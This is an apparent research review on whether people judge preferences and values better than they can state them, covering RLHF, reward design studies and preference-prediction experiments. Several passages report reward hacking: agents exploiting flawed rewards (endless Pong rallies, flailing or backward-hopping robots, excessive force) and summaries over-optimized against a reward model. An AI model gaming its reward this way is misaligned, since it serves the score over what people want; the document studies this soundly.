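# Do People Judge Preferences and Values Better Than They Can State Them? The Evidence

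## The claim and how it can be tested

People often find it hard to describe what they want but easy to say whether they like what they get. This causes trouble when someone else has to act on their wishes. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveler would have rejected it on seeing the layover, but the instruction didn't rule it out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable.

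People usually express this claim as "I'll know it when I see it", which conflates several abilities. *Judging* means choosing between, ranking or rating existing options, as when a traveler picks one of two itineraries. *Articulating* means putting into words, rules or numbers what one wants or what drives one's choices, for example "the cheapest flight, but no layover over four hours unless it saves me $300". *Producing* means making the good outcome oneself, in this case by finding the flights and fitting them together. *Endorsing* means accepting someone else's statement of one's preferences, as when a travel agent says "you seem to pay about $30 to avoid each hour in an airport" and the traveler thinks it over and agrees.

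### Three claims in one

"People judge better than they can articulate" can mean that people's choices carry more information than their descriptions, that people can prefer work they could not produce, or that people can recognize a correct description they could not have written. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The traveler's last ten bookings might let a stranger predict the next one better than a paragraph of written instructions would. This is a claim about what people manage to write down, not about what language can express. As Ellis and Huang point out, a statement can in principle be as precise as one likes, while a limited number of choices usually fits many different preferences. Choices are also a poor guide to reasons. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of two chatbot replies to the nonsense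 message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask what the user means. The annotator preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", came across as snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that the annotator likes detail.

The claim about producing is the one AI researchers tend to state most confidently. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training AI with human feedback, Lambert says it is "far easier to judge than to generate" and illustrates the point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can have a favorite without being able to write either. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) extends the idea to outcomes of every kind, citing as evidence that far more people criticize outcomes than bring them about. That is weak evidence, because it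 shows that criticism is common but not that the critics are right.

Judging is also not necessarily easier than producing. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops running) is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. So the advantage of judging over producing depends on the task. The goldfish poems mainly need to please the reader, but a reader can like a summary of a medical paper and miss an error in it.

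Recognizing a correct description is yet another kind of task. The traveler can dislike a twenty-hour layover on sight, but to check a sentence such as "you pay about $30 to avoid each hour in an airport," the traveler has to remember past choices or imagine new ones, and then work out whether the sentence fits them. Whatever makes outcomes easy to judge may not help much with that.

It is also harder to test, because the experimenter needs to know which description is correct. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their own values without knowing which was which. One came from their answers to a standard questionnaire, and a language model had inferred the other from their casual conversations. Three quarters of them chose the questionnaire chart as the better picture. The remaining quarter were not necessarily mistaken, because the questionnaire answers could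 themselves be wrong. One participant realized, on seeing the model's interpretation, that she had misread some of the questionnaire's items.

This last ability matters because some proposals have an AI system draft a statement of human values for people to accept or reject. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview people and write up what mattered to them as a "values card", which they could edit until it satisfied them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked chatbot answers. In one of the procedures the company tried, a reasoning model turned their rankings and explanations into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants. Bell and colleagues also use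 a language model to write principles from what people say, but they insist that the results are only candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify. These schemes work only if people check a draft more reliably than they would write one. If they do not, the case for a human author is stronger. Companies do use human authors. For example, the philosopher Amanda Askell is the primary author of the current constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* is more pessimistic, and argues that nobody can reliably tell a good goal for an AI from one whose success would be worse than extinction. If that is right, a final human check gives little protection.

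### What "better" is measured against

To say that people do one thing better than another, a researcher needs a standard, and different standards can lead to different conclusions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, illustrates this with a story. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky lists several ways to explain why giving Fred box A does not help: he will be disappointed when he opens it, he will later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

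The easiest standard to apply is what the person goes on to choose, because nobody has to decide what is good for them. Yudkowsky leaves this standard out, but Ellis and Huang use it. Their subjects chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote down their preferences, then chose between 13 new pairs. Each source of information scored a point for every new choice that an AI could predict from it. The weakness of this standard is that predicting a repeated mistake counts as a success. If Fred asks for box A every day, a predictor that always answers "A" gets a perfect score even though Fred never gets a diamond.

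This standard also favors choices over words from the start. If a person writes "I want to save more" and then spends the money, it counts the statement as a bad description, though the statement might be accurate and the person might have weak self-control. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the temptation of immediate rewards, or the wish to look good, makes their statements differ from their choices.

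In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) name five conditions under which choices are likely to depart from a person's actual interests: the person passively accepts a default, the decision is complex, the person has little experience with it, a third party is marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. They suggest giving more weight to choices people make after long experience, and some weight to people's own reports. On that view, a single early choice is weak evidence of what a person prefers.

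Testing against a known score gives an objective result and avoids the problem of repeated mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid a video game's points from an AI system, trained the system on people's comparisons alone, and measured how many points it earned. But such a score exists only where somebody has already written down the goal, so comparisons weren't needed in the first place. Success in these cases is encouraging for tasks such as writing poems or planning travel, but it doesn't test whether comparisons work for them.

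Later satisfaction, which Fred's disappointment reflects, comes closer to what people care about. But it depends on luck as well as the quality of the choice, since a sensible booking can end in a cancelled flight. People also see only the option they took. If box A had held a pearl, Fred might have been content, and a survey would have recorded a good decision.

The last standard is the judgment of an expert, or of the person after more information and thought. A choice the person never regrets can be a mistake only by this standard. But the expert may want something different from what the person wants, and a person's considered view can depend on who supplied the information. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the corrected wish to the person as they are now. When the distance is short, the person readily agrees once someone explains, as Fred would about box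 B. At a long distance, the person finds the corrected wish "blankly incomprehensible", and it becomes hard to say in what sense it is still theirs. Yudkowsky thinks that between ordinary people, the matter ends when Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

A result on one of these standards does not establish the same result on the others. For example, a person's choices might predict their next choice better than their descriptions of what they want do, but be worse at predicting what they will be glad of in a year.

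### From comparisons to scores

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want or would choose, from *revealed preferences*, which are what their actual choices or ratings imply they want. The traveler's instruction is a stated preference, and turning down the cheap ticket reveals a different one. Researchers sometimes classify the same kind of choice differently. Ellis and Huang treat comparisons between lotteries as revealed preferences, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, presumably because the person is answering a question.

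The distinction matters in AI because many training methods need a *reward function*, a formula that scores an AI system's behavior and that training tries to maximize. A game's points can serve as the formula, but nobody knows how to write one that scores how kind and clear an explanation is. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people don't have to state what makes an output good. Instead they, usually as paid labelers, compare or rank the system's outputs. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which output people will prefer and gives each one a score. Training then adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score highly. Nobody has to say how much honesty counts against tone or length, because the reward model, as Lambert puts it, compresses all of them into a single number.

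The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option A has score *a* and option B has score *b*, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(a)}{\exp(a) + \exp(b)}$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that people choose A. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance is 2.718/(2.718 + 1), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If travelers choose the direct flight over the one with the layover 73 times in 100, the direct flight's score ends up about one point higher.

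People also misread the question or click the wrong button, even when one option is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. With a gap of 1, the predicted share for A becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or 71%. The adjustment matters more when A is far ahead. The predicted share cannot exceed 95%, so a mistaken vote for a terrible option does not change the scores much.

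The formula allows only for random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from their interests in systematic ways, and the formula scores a systematic mistake as if it were a preference. If labelers reliably overrate long answers, long answers get high scores, and collecting more comparisons only makes those scores more precise. Behavior alone cannot even rule out that a person chooses against their own preferences every time, a result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). Ruling this out requires an assumption about people that does not come from the data. The formula also presupposes that each option has a score for the person before anyone asks, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values.

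## What training AI on comparisons has shown

AI developers have collected human comparisons by the tens of thousands, trained systems on them and measured how the systems performed. Some of these experiments offer evidence on whether people convey a goal better by judging than by describing it, and others on whether people can judge work that is better than anything they would produce. Hardly any of the researchers set out to measure a human ability, so their results need careful reading.

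### Comparisons and written goals

Christiano and colleagues hid the score of a task and trained an *agent* on comparisons alone. An agent is a program that chooses one action after another, and here it moved a simulated robot or played an Atari game. At first it acted at random. Software cut recordings of its behavior into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to a person in pairs. The person marked one clip as better, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them. A reward model then learned to score each moment of behavior so that the scores in a preferred clip tended to add up to more than the scores in the rejected one. The agent practiced whatever earned a high predicted score, and as its behavior changed, the person compared new clips.

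This loop lets the person comparing clips react to mistakes as they appear, whereas someone writing down the goal in advance would have to foresee them. In one variant, a computer supplied all the answers at the start of training and none later. Agents playing the table-tennis game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

People answered 700 of these questions for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, spending three to five seconds on each question and less than an hour on each task. Agents trained on their answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on answers from a computer that always picked the clip with the higher true score. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just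 as useful as a computer answer. These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single training run.

On one task, making a robot called Ant move, training on human answers worked better than training on the computer's. This is probably because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which is a useful hint about how to move. That part of the success came from putting the hint into words. The contractors had a description of one or two sentences for every task, so they were applying a goal that somebody had already stated.

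The Atari results are more mixed. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game matched or beat agents trained on the game's score in a few games and did worse in others. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of that game lasting a second or two are hard to understand. In the racing game Enduro, agents learned better from human comparisons than from the score. The score rewards passing other cars, which an agent rarely does by accident, while people gave credit for getting closer to them.

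In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The simulation had no built-in score for backflips, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They thought it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for such behavior by hand, but that was an opinion. The result shows that comparisons were enough to teach the backflip, but it doesn't show that a written formula would have failed.

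Other experiments show how people fare at writing such formulas. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour with a very small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. It is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to choose four numbers, the points the agent earns per step in each combination of hunger and thirst. Here is the goal itself written as points, next to the choice of one participant:

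| Agent's condition | The goal as points | One participant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

With the numbers in the right-hand column, the agent's best strategy is to drink forever and never eat, even though the column looks sensible as a list of how good each condition is. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points per step, up to 60 over the whole game. If it sets off for the food, it may get thirsty on the way and then lose a point on every step until it is back at the water.

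Such mistakes were common. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants setting the points according to how good each condition was, which 83% did. Only about 30% remarked that points add up over time.

I̶t would be easy to read too much into this.

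The participants knew the exact goal and could have stated it in a sentence. One point per fed step would have been correct, and the available training methods could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other incentives, and a cash bonus for the best cumulative performance gave them a reason to try to speed up learning. The experiment therefore shows that trained people translated a clear goal into numbers badly, but it is weaker evidence of how well people can put their wants into plain words. The errors also came from a kind of judging, since participants rated conditions one at a time when the agent would add the ratings up.

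Choosing between formulas that someone else has written is hard too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the same game, based on ones that Booth's participants had written. The practitioners also had video clips of 12 rounds of play and a ranking of them, which they understood to reflect an expert's preferences. With only this information, they picked the better function 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked the better one 93% of the time when they also saw a number for how well each function agreed with the ranking, and 95% when a chart was added.

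The paper explains the agreement number with a self-driving car. Suppose a formula gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than the parked car, but most people would rather the car stayed parked. These four options (safe trip, parked, crash and the one-in-ten gamble) make six pairs. The formula and the person agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the agreement is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Someone could easily think the scores 10, 0 and −50 were reasonable, and would notice the problem only when comparing the gamble with the parked car.

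However, the "expert" ranking in this experiment came from the game's own measure of success, not from a person. The result therefore shows that a correct ranking helps people check a formula, not that people's rankings are correct. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to fit those preferences. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the agreement number, and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Both groups could also see examples of the judge's choices, so the number only helped people use judgments they already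 had. Practitioners who saw the number still changed the weights 44 times on average.

### Judging work and producing it

Most of the evidence that people can judge work that is better than what people produce comes from text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They trained some language models to imitate these summaries, and trained others further on about 65,000 comparisons made by paid labelers. Labelers preferred the summaries of a small comparison-trained model to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-trained model ten times its size 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from the comparison-trained models' longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, labelers still preferred the summaries of a larger comparison-trained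 model to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The labelers had not written the summaries they rejected, though. Reddit users had quickly written those as a line under a post, while the labelers were paid and had detailed instructions. Training on an equal amount of high-quality human summaries would have been a fairer test, but Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect them. Human-written summaries can also be easy to beat. On a set of news articles, the labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary.

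*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) comes closer to comparing the two abilities in the same people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to users' requests and ranked answers that AI systems had written. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 first learned to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 requests. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 requests. A reward model learned from these rankings, and further training with it produced InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the imitation-only model about 73% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

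This comparison is also uneven. InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as written answers, so it had more human work behind it, and of a different kind. The training methods also differ in ways unrelated to human ability. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a model that learns by imitation gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than picking the wrong synonym. A labeler who compares two whole answers can mark the invented fact down. Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from this difference, even if the labelers write as well as they judge.

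There is still a good argument that people can recognize better answers than they can write. A model that imitates a group of writers learns from their careless answers as well as their good ones, and has no example better than their best. A model that learns from comparisons can try many answers and occasionally write one that no labeler would have thought of. The labeler only has to notice that it is better. As with the goldfish poems, the argument is strongest for qualities that readers can judge from the text alone, such as clarity or tone.

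Written feedback can also work well when people are responding to a specific output. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on a model's summaries, the model revised the summaries, and the researchers trained a model on the best revisions. Using only 100 written comments, they produced a model whose summaries evaluators preferred to human ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 44% for the same model trained on its unrevised summaries. The gain is modest, and the method can't be compared directly with the 65,000 comparisons because the experiments used different models. But the result suggests that people can say at least some of what they want, since a person who could not write a general rule for good summaries may have no trouble saying that a particular summary leaves out the ending.

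All these models are now obsolete. Their win rates provide little evidence about current AI but are still useful as evidence about the people who judged.

In driving, a task outside language, what people want can differ from what they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people tend to prefer a car that drives much more defensively than they do. So a car that learned from its owner's driving would get the owner's preference wrong, even though the owner knows how to drive.

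The participants also tended to prefer the style they believed was their own, which complicates the case for ranking judging above articulating. An owner who said "drive like me" would get a driving style they didn't want if the manufacturer measured how they drive. Describing that style in words, as cautious and patient, might well get them the style they wanted, because the description would be a decent guide to their preferences even though it was false about their driving. A single description would probably not cover everything, since the preferred style also varied with the situation on the road. A passenger may also reasonably want something different from a driver, who knows what the car is about to do.

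### What successful training proves

When labelers prefer a trained model's output, training has given them what they like, but the output may not be better. Stiennon and colleagues report that in previous work on summaries, labelers were happy with results that the researchers thought fairly poor. Those labelers tended to like summaries that copied sentences from the original. Stiennon and colleagues responded by writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving labelers regular feedback, so they got better comparisons partly by stating what they wanted.

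Ouyang and colleagues say their method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to "human values" more broadly. Labelers who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the result isn't limited to the 40 people who produced the data. Labelers also checked a matter of fact rather than preference, whether answers included made-up information. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

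The robotics tasks have the firmest standard because they already had a true score, but even there, success doesn't mean that each answer was right. Suppose 101 people compare the same two clips, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. A reward model similarly benefits from pooling many unreliable answers about related clips. In the Atari games, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer computer-generated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labeling errors and inconsistency between contractors may explain some of this gap. Training can therefore work well with judges who are too unreliable to trust with a single important decision. Pooling does not correct the systematic mistakes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about.

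Failed training is also weak evidence about human judgment, because the agent learns from a reward model, which can have errors of its own. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models harder and harder against an early reward model. Labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that labelers liked less. The reward model also favored long summaries more than people did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time. A chatbot may therefore be long-winded because labelers like long answers, or because the reward model exaggerates a slight preference for them.

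### Comparisons, written criteria and AI judges since 2025

Researchers still fit reward models to human comparisons. After finding how much work it took to adjust weights by hand, Muslimani and colleagues learned reward functions directly from comparisons, including for distinct driving styles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They tried to improve on the standard method, which dates from 2017.

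The biggest change is that, in robotics research, a language model can now read a description of a task and write the reward function as computer code. An agent trains on that function, and the model revises the code using a report on how the agent did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such methods, reports that the results typically far surpass reward functions written by people. Experiments like Booth's therefore make a weaker practical case for comparisons than they once did. If people can say in a sentence what the robot should do, their trouble with numbers matters much less than it did in 2023.

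Someone still needs to look at the result. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had moved naturally. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed their way forward. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The task descriptions specified the goal but little about how to reach it, and people saw at once that the walking was wrong.

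The raters could not see everything, however. For simple jobs with a robot arm, such as pressing a button, their view of whether the robot had succeeded matched the official score closely, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Some of the disagreement came from flaws in the scores, since a robot could earn a high one by hopping backwards. But some of it came from things a video doesn't show, such as how hard a robot is pressing. Christiano and colleagues met the same limit in 2017 and removed a penalty for excessive force in the robots' joints from their tasks, because a person watching the clips could not see that force.

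AI systems increasingly do the judging as well. Since 2022, developers of language models have used *AI feedback*, in which a model does some of the ranking in place of human labelers, often by applying written principles. Rankings can also be used to revise written principles, as in OpenAI's experiment with turning people's rankings into proposed changes to its Model Spec. In the robotics comparison, one method used a model's ratings of images from the recordings instead of the official score, and it did better than all but one of the published methods that used the score. But the AI judge also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task, and the researchers discovered this only when they looked at the clips themselves.

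## Direct tests of choices against written preferences

The training experiments rarely collected both comparisons and descriptions from the same people. A more direct test collects both from each person and checks which better predicts what that person does next. Researchers have run several of these tests since 2024, usually with an AI model making the predictions.

### Thirteen choices or a paragraph

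Ellis and Huang designed their lottery experiment to make this comparison. They recruited adults in the United States online and kept 267 after dropping six whose instructions were meaningless and 23 who had pasted text in. Each person first chose between two lotteries 13 times. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, in others the two were close, and the rest tested for a well-known inconsistency in how people treat risk. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. A cash bonus depended on a randomly drawn lottery that either the person or one of the agents had picked, so vague instructions could cost them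 money.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that saw only the person's first 13 choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the person got 65%, because in some pairs nearly everyone prefers the same lottery. The choices therefore added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. The difference appeared in all three kinds of lottery pair and is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about one extra correct prediction in 33.

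Two choices between close lotteries, or two from the pairs that tested for inconsistency, were enough for the agent to predict as well on average as it did from the written instructions. Two choices from the easy pairs brought it only to 68%, since most people answer those the same way. More sophisticated analysis of all 13 choices would probably not have helped much, since a standard economic model of risk-taking fitted to them predicted 75% of the new choices.

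### Was language the problem, or the writer?

Ellis and Huang also had Claude write instructions describing each person's preferences, based on that person's 13 choices and the same directions the person had received. An agent that saw only Claude's description predicted 73% of the new choices. This was significantly better than an agent that saw the person's own instructions, and statistically indistinguishable from one that saw the choices themselves. Words could therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, but people's own instructions left some of it out.

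The AI's descriptions were more than six times as long, at 1,546 characters on average against 239. They also had a different vocabulary. People used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as the AI did, while the AI used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. (The expected value of a lottery is its average payout, with each prize weighted by its probability.)

The experiment doesn't show why people's descriptions fell short. Some people may not have known what rule they were following, and others may have known it and left it out. The AI worked from the choices, so its success doesn't show that the person could have recognized the rule, let alone written it. The experiment also didn't ask people whether they would endorse the AI's version. Some AI models also find it hard to write a good description. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions and predicted choices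 from them, 71% of its predictions were correct, no better than with the people's own descriptions. With Claude's descriptions, 74% were correct.

Lotteries consist of prizes and probabilities, so they are unusually easy to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of people's preferences can be put into words in seven other fields. They used 2.8 million texts and records of which ones people had accepted, rewarded or voted for. AI systems searched these records for criteria that predicted success, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for stories, and scored every text on them. The researchers then compared predictions based on these scores with those of a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes.

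When predicting upvotes on short stories posted to Reddit, the full model had a 79.2% chance of ranking a popular story above an unpopular one. The written criteria, combined with some simple computer checks, had a 66.5% chance. Guessing gives 50%, so the criteria and checks achieved 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing (16.5 of 29.2 points). That share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

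These are the preferences of groups, and no person wrote the criteria, so the figures don't measure how well anyone can state their preferences. They suggest that even an excellent writer would leave out more when describing preferences about stories than about lotteries. Two people who read texts that the criteria had underrated often noticed that the texts were novel, clear or surprising, but found it difficult to describe those qualities further. Spangher and colleagues tried hard to remove irrelevant clues that the full model might use, but they don't claim that what the criteria miss is knowledge nobody can put into words.

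### Who gains from choosing

In the lottery experiment, the agent given the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent given the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest for people whose choices broke a standard rule of decision theory. Under this rule, someone who prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because both probabilities have been divided by four. Many people switch to the $40 instead.

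Ellis and Huang gave each person four opportunities to show this or a closely related inconsistency. Among people who never did, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each inconsistency widened the gap by about 1.5 points, to roughly 7 points for people who showed all four. A plausible reason is that "I avoid risk" describes consistent people fairly well, while inconsistent people have to explain that they value certainty itself, beyond the difference in odds. Their choices reflect this even if they have never noticed it.

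People were poor at telling which method suited them. When they chose whether an agent given their choices or one given their instructions should act for them, 56% picked the one that did better, excluding ties, which is not reliably better than chance. Most followed their own expectations, with 82% picking the agent they thought would do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. Some of these mistakes were bad luck, because the agents were scored on only 13 new choices and a single prediction changed a score by nearly 8 percentage points. A person could sensibly pick the agent that would have done better over more choices and still be counted as wrong.

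A real assistant will often have both kinds of information and have to choose between them when they conflict. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new choices. When a single agent received both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

### Priorities on a survey and ratings of real answers

Most other comparisons give people less freedom to express themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then wrote messages of their own, saw up to four AI models answer each opening message, and rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Afterwards they rated how much each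 quality had mattered in picking their favorite. These ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated at the start.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the ratings that 1,396 of these people gave to 29,347 answers. They estimated how much different features of an answer counted toward its rating, a method psychologists call policy capturing. Because they compared answers to the same message, differences in topic could not explain the results. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey did not ask about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the average for its message scored 5.56 points higher, while one that was one standard deviation more relevant scored 3.69 points higher. Answers with refusals or disclaimers tended to get lower ratings.

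They then checked whether people who ranked a quality highly also rewarded it more. For each of the seven qualities, they chose a measure that a computer could calculate from the text. The measure for "factual and informative" was how many numbers and capitalized words appeared per 100 words, and the measure for safety was the number of cautious phrases. On average, people's priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to the matching measure. This could mean that people say they care about facts but don't reward them.

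The text measures, however, were poor substitutes for what people had in mind. Length was associated with how factual people found an answer, but figures and capitalized words had almost no association with it. So Chen and colleagues also used other participants' average opinion of each model, such as how factual they had found its answers. By this measure, people's priorities did predict their ratings. Those who cared more about facts than about other qualities gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. The average coefficient linking priorities to ratings was 0.93, compared with 0.08 (indistinguishable from zero) for the text measures. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, the link disappeared.

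The first result may therefore reflect a mismatch between the survey's words and the researchers' measures rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The evidence doesn't settle this, because an average of many people's opinions is less noisy than a feature of one text, and that alone could make a link easier to detect. The opinions also overlap heavily, since models that people found factual tended to be ones they also found helpful and creative.

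People could also give useful information about length when they had an actual answer to react to. Those who wrote in their feedback that answers should be shorter rewarded length less in their other conversations, including later ones. People's stated general priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. This fits the earlier evidence from written comments on summaries.

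None of this personal information improved prediction much. A model of what participants liked in general put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding a person's stated priorities made no detectable difference, and neither did adding how they had weighted the features in their other conversations. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 points, which came from adding either written feedback or a record of which models the person had liked before, though the gain from the record could be chance. Building a better model of people in general gained 1.11 points.

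The likely reason is that people had a median of only six conversations. People differ consistently in how much they reward length, but estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. Two lottery choices were much more informative about the next choice than six conversations are about a seventh, because the lotteries were much alike and the conversations were about different subjects.

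### Emails and literary taste

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose, 15 times each, which of two emails they would rather have AI help them write. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the other person, and whether they were routine. At the end, people ranked these four factors by importance. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and one based on weights derived from the choices predicted 61.3%. Counting all four factors equally predicted 58.9%, so using people's rankings did not improve the predictions.

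People ranked urgency first, but it had no effect on their choices, while effort mattered most. Lai and colleagues describe this as a complete inversion, which is too strong because the average ranks were almost level, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. People were wrong about urgency but did not dismiss effort. The weights in the better rule also came from the same 750 choices, which may have made the rule look more accurate than it is.

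*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then each chose one excerpt from each of 100 pairs. The excerpts were about 150 words long. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices. The best methods based on the survey answers predicted about 61% to 63%.

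Much of this gap may not be real. Training ran for ten rounds, and Chung and colleagues kept the round that scored best on the test pairs, using only ten pairs at a time. If ten people each answered ten such questions by flipping a coin, the best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training are much more alike than separate coin flippers, so the inflation is smaller here, but it could still be large. A simpler method without this selection was right about 62% of the time when it used a reader's own choices, roughly the same as the survey.

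The survey also limited how readers could express their taste. It consisted mostly of checkboxes and scales, and a reader who ticks "crime/mystery/thriller" has said little about which of two short passages they will like. Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may not have covered enough. Asking each reader to write a page about what they love and hate in a piece of writing would have been a better test of how well they can state their preferences.

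### Chatbots tuned to their users

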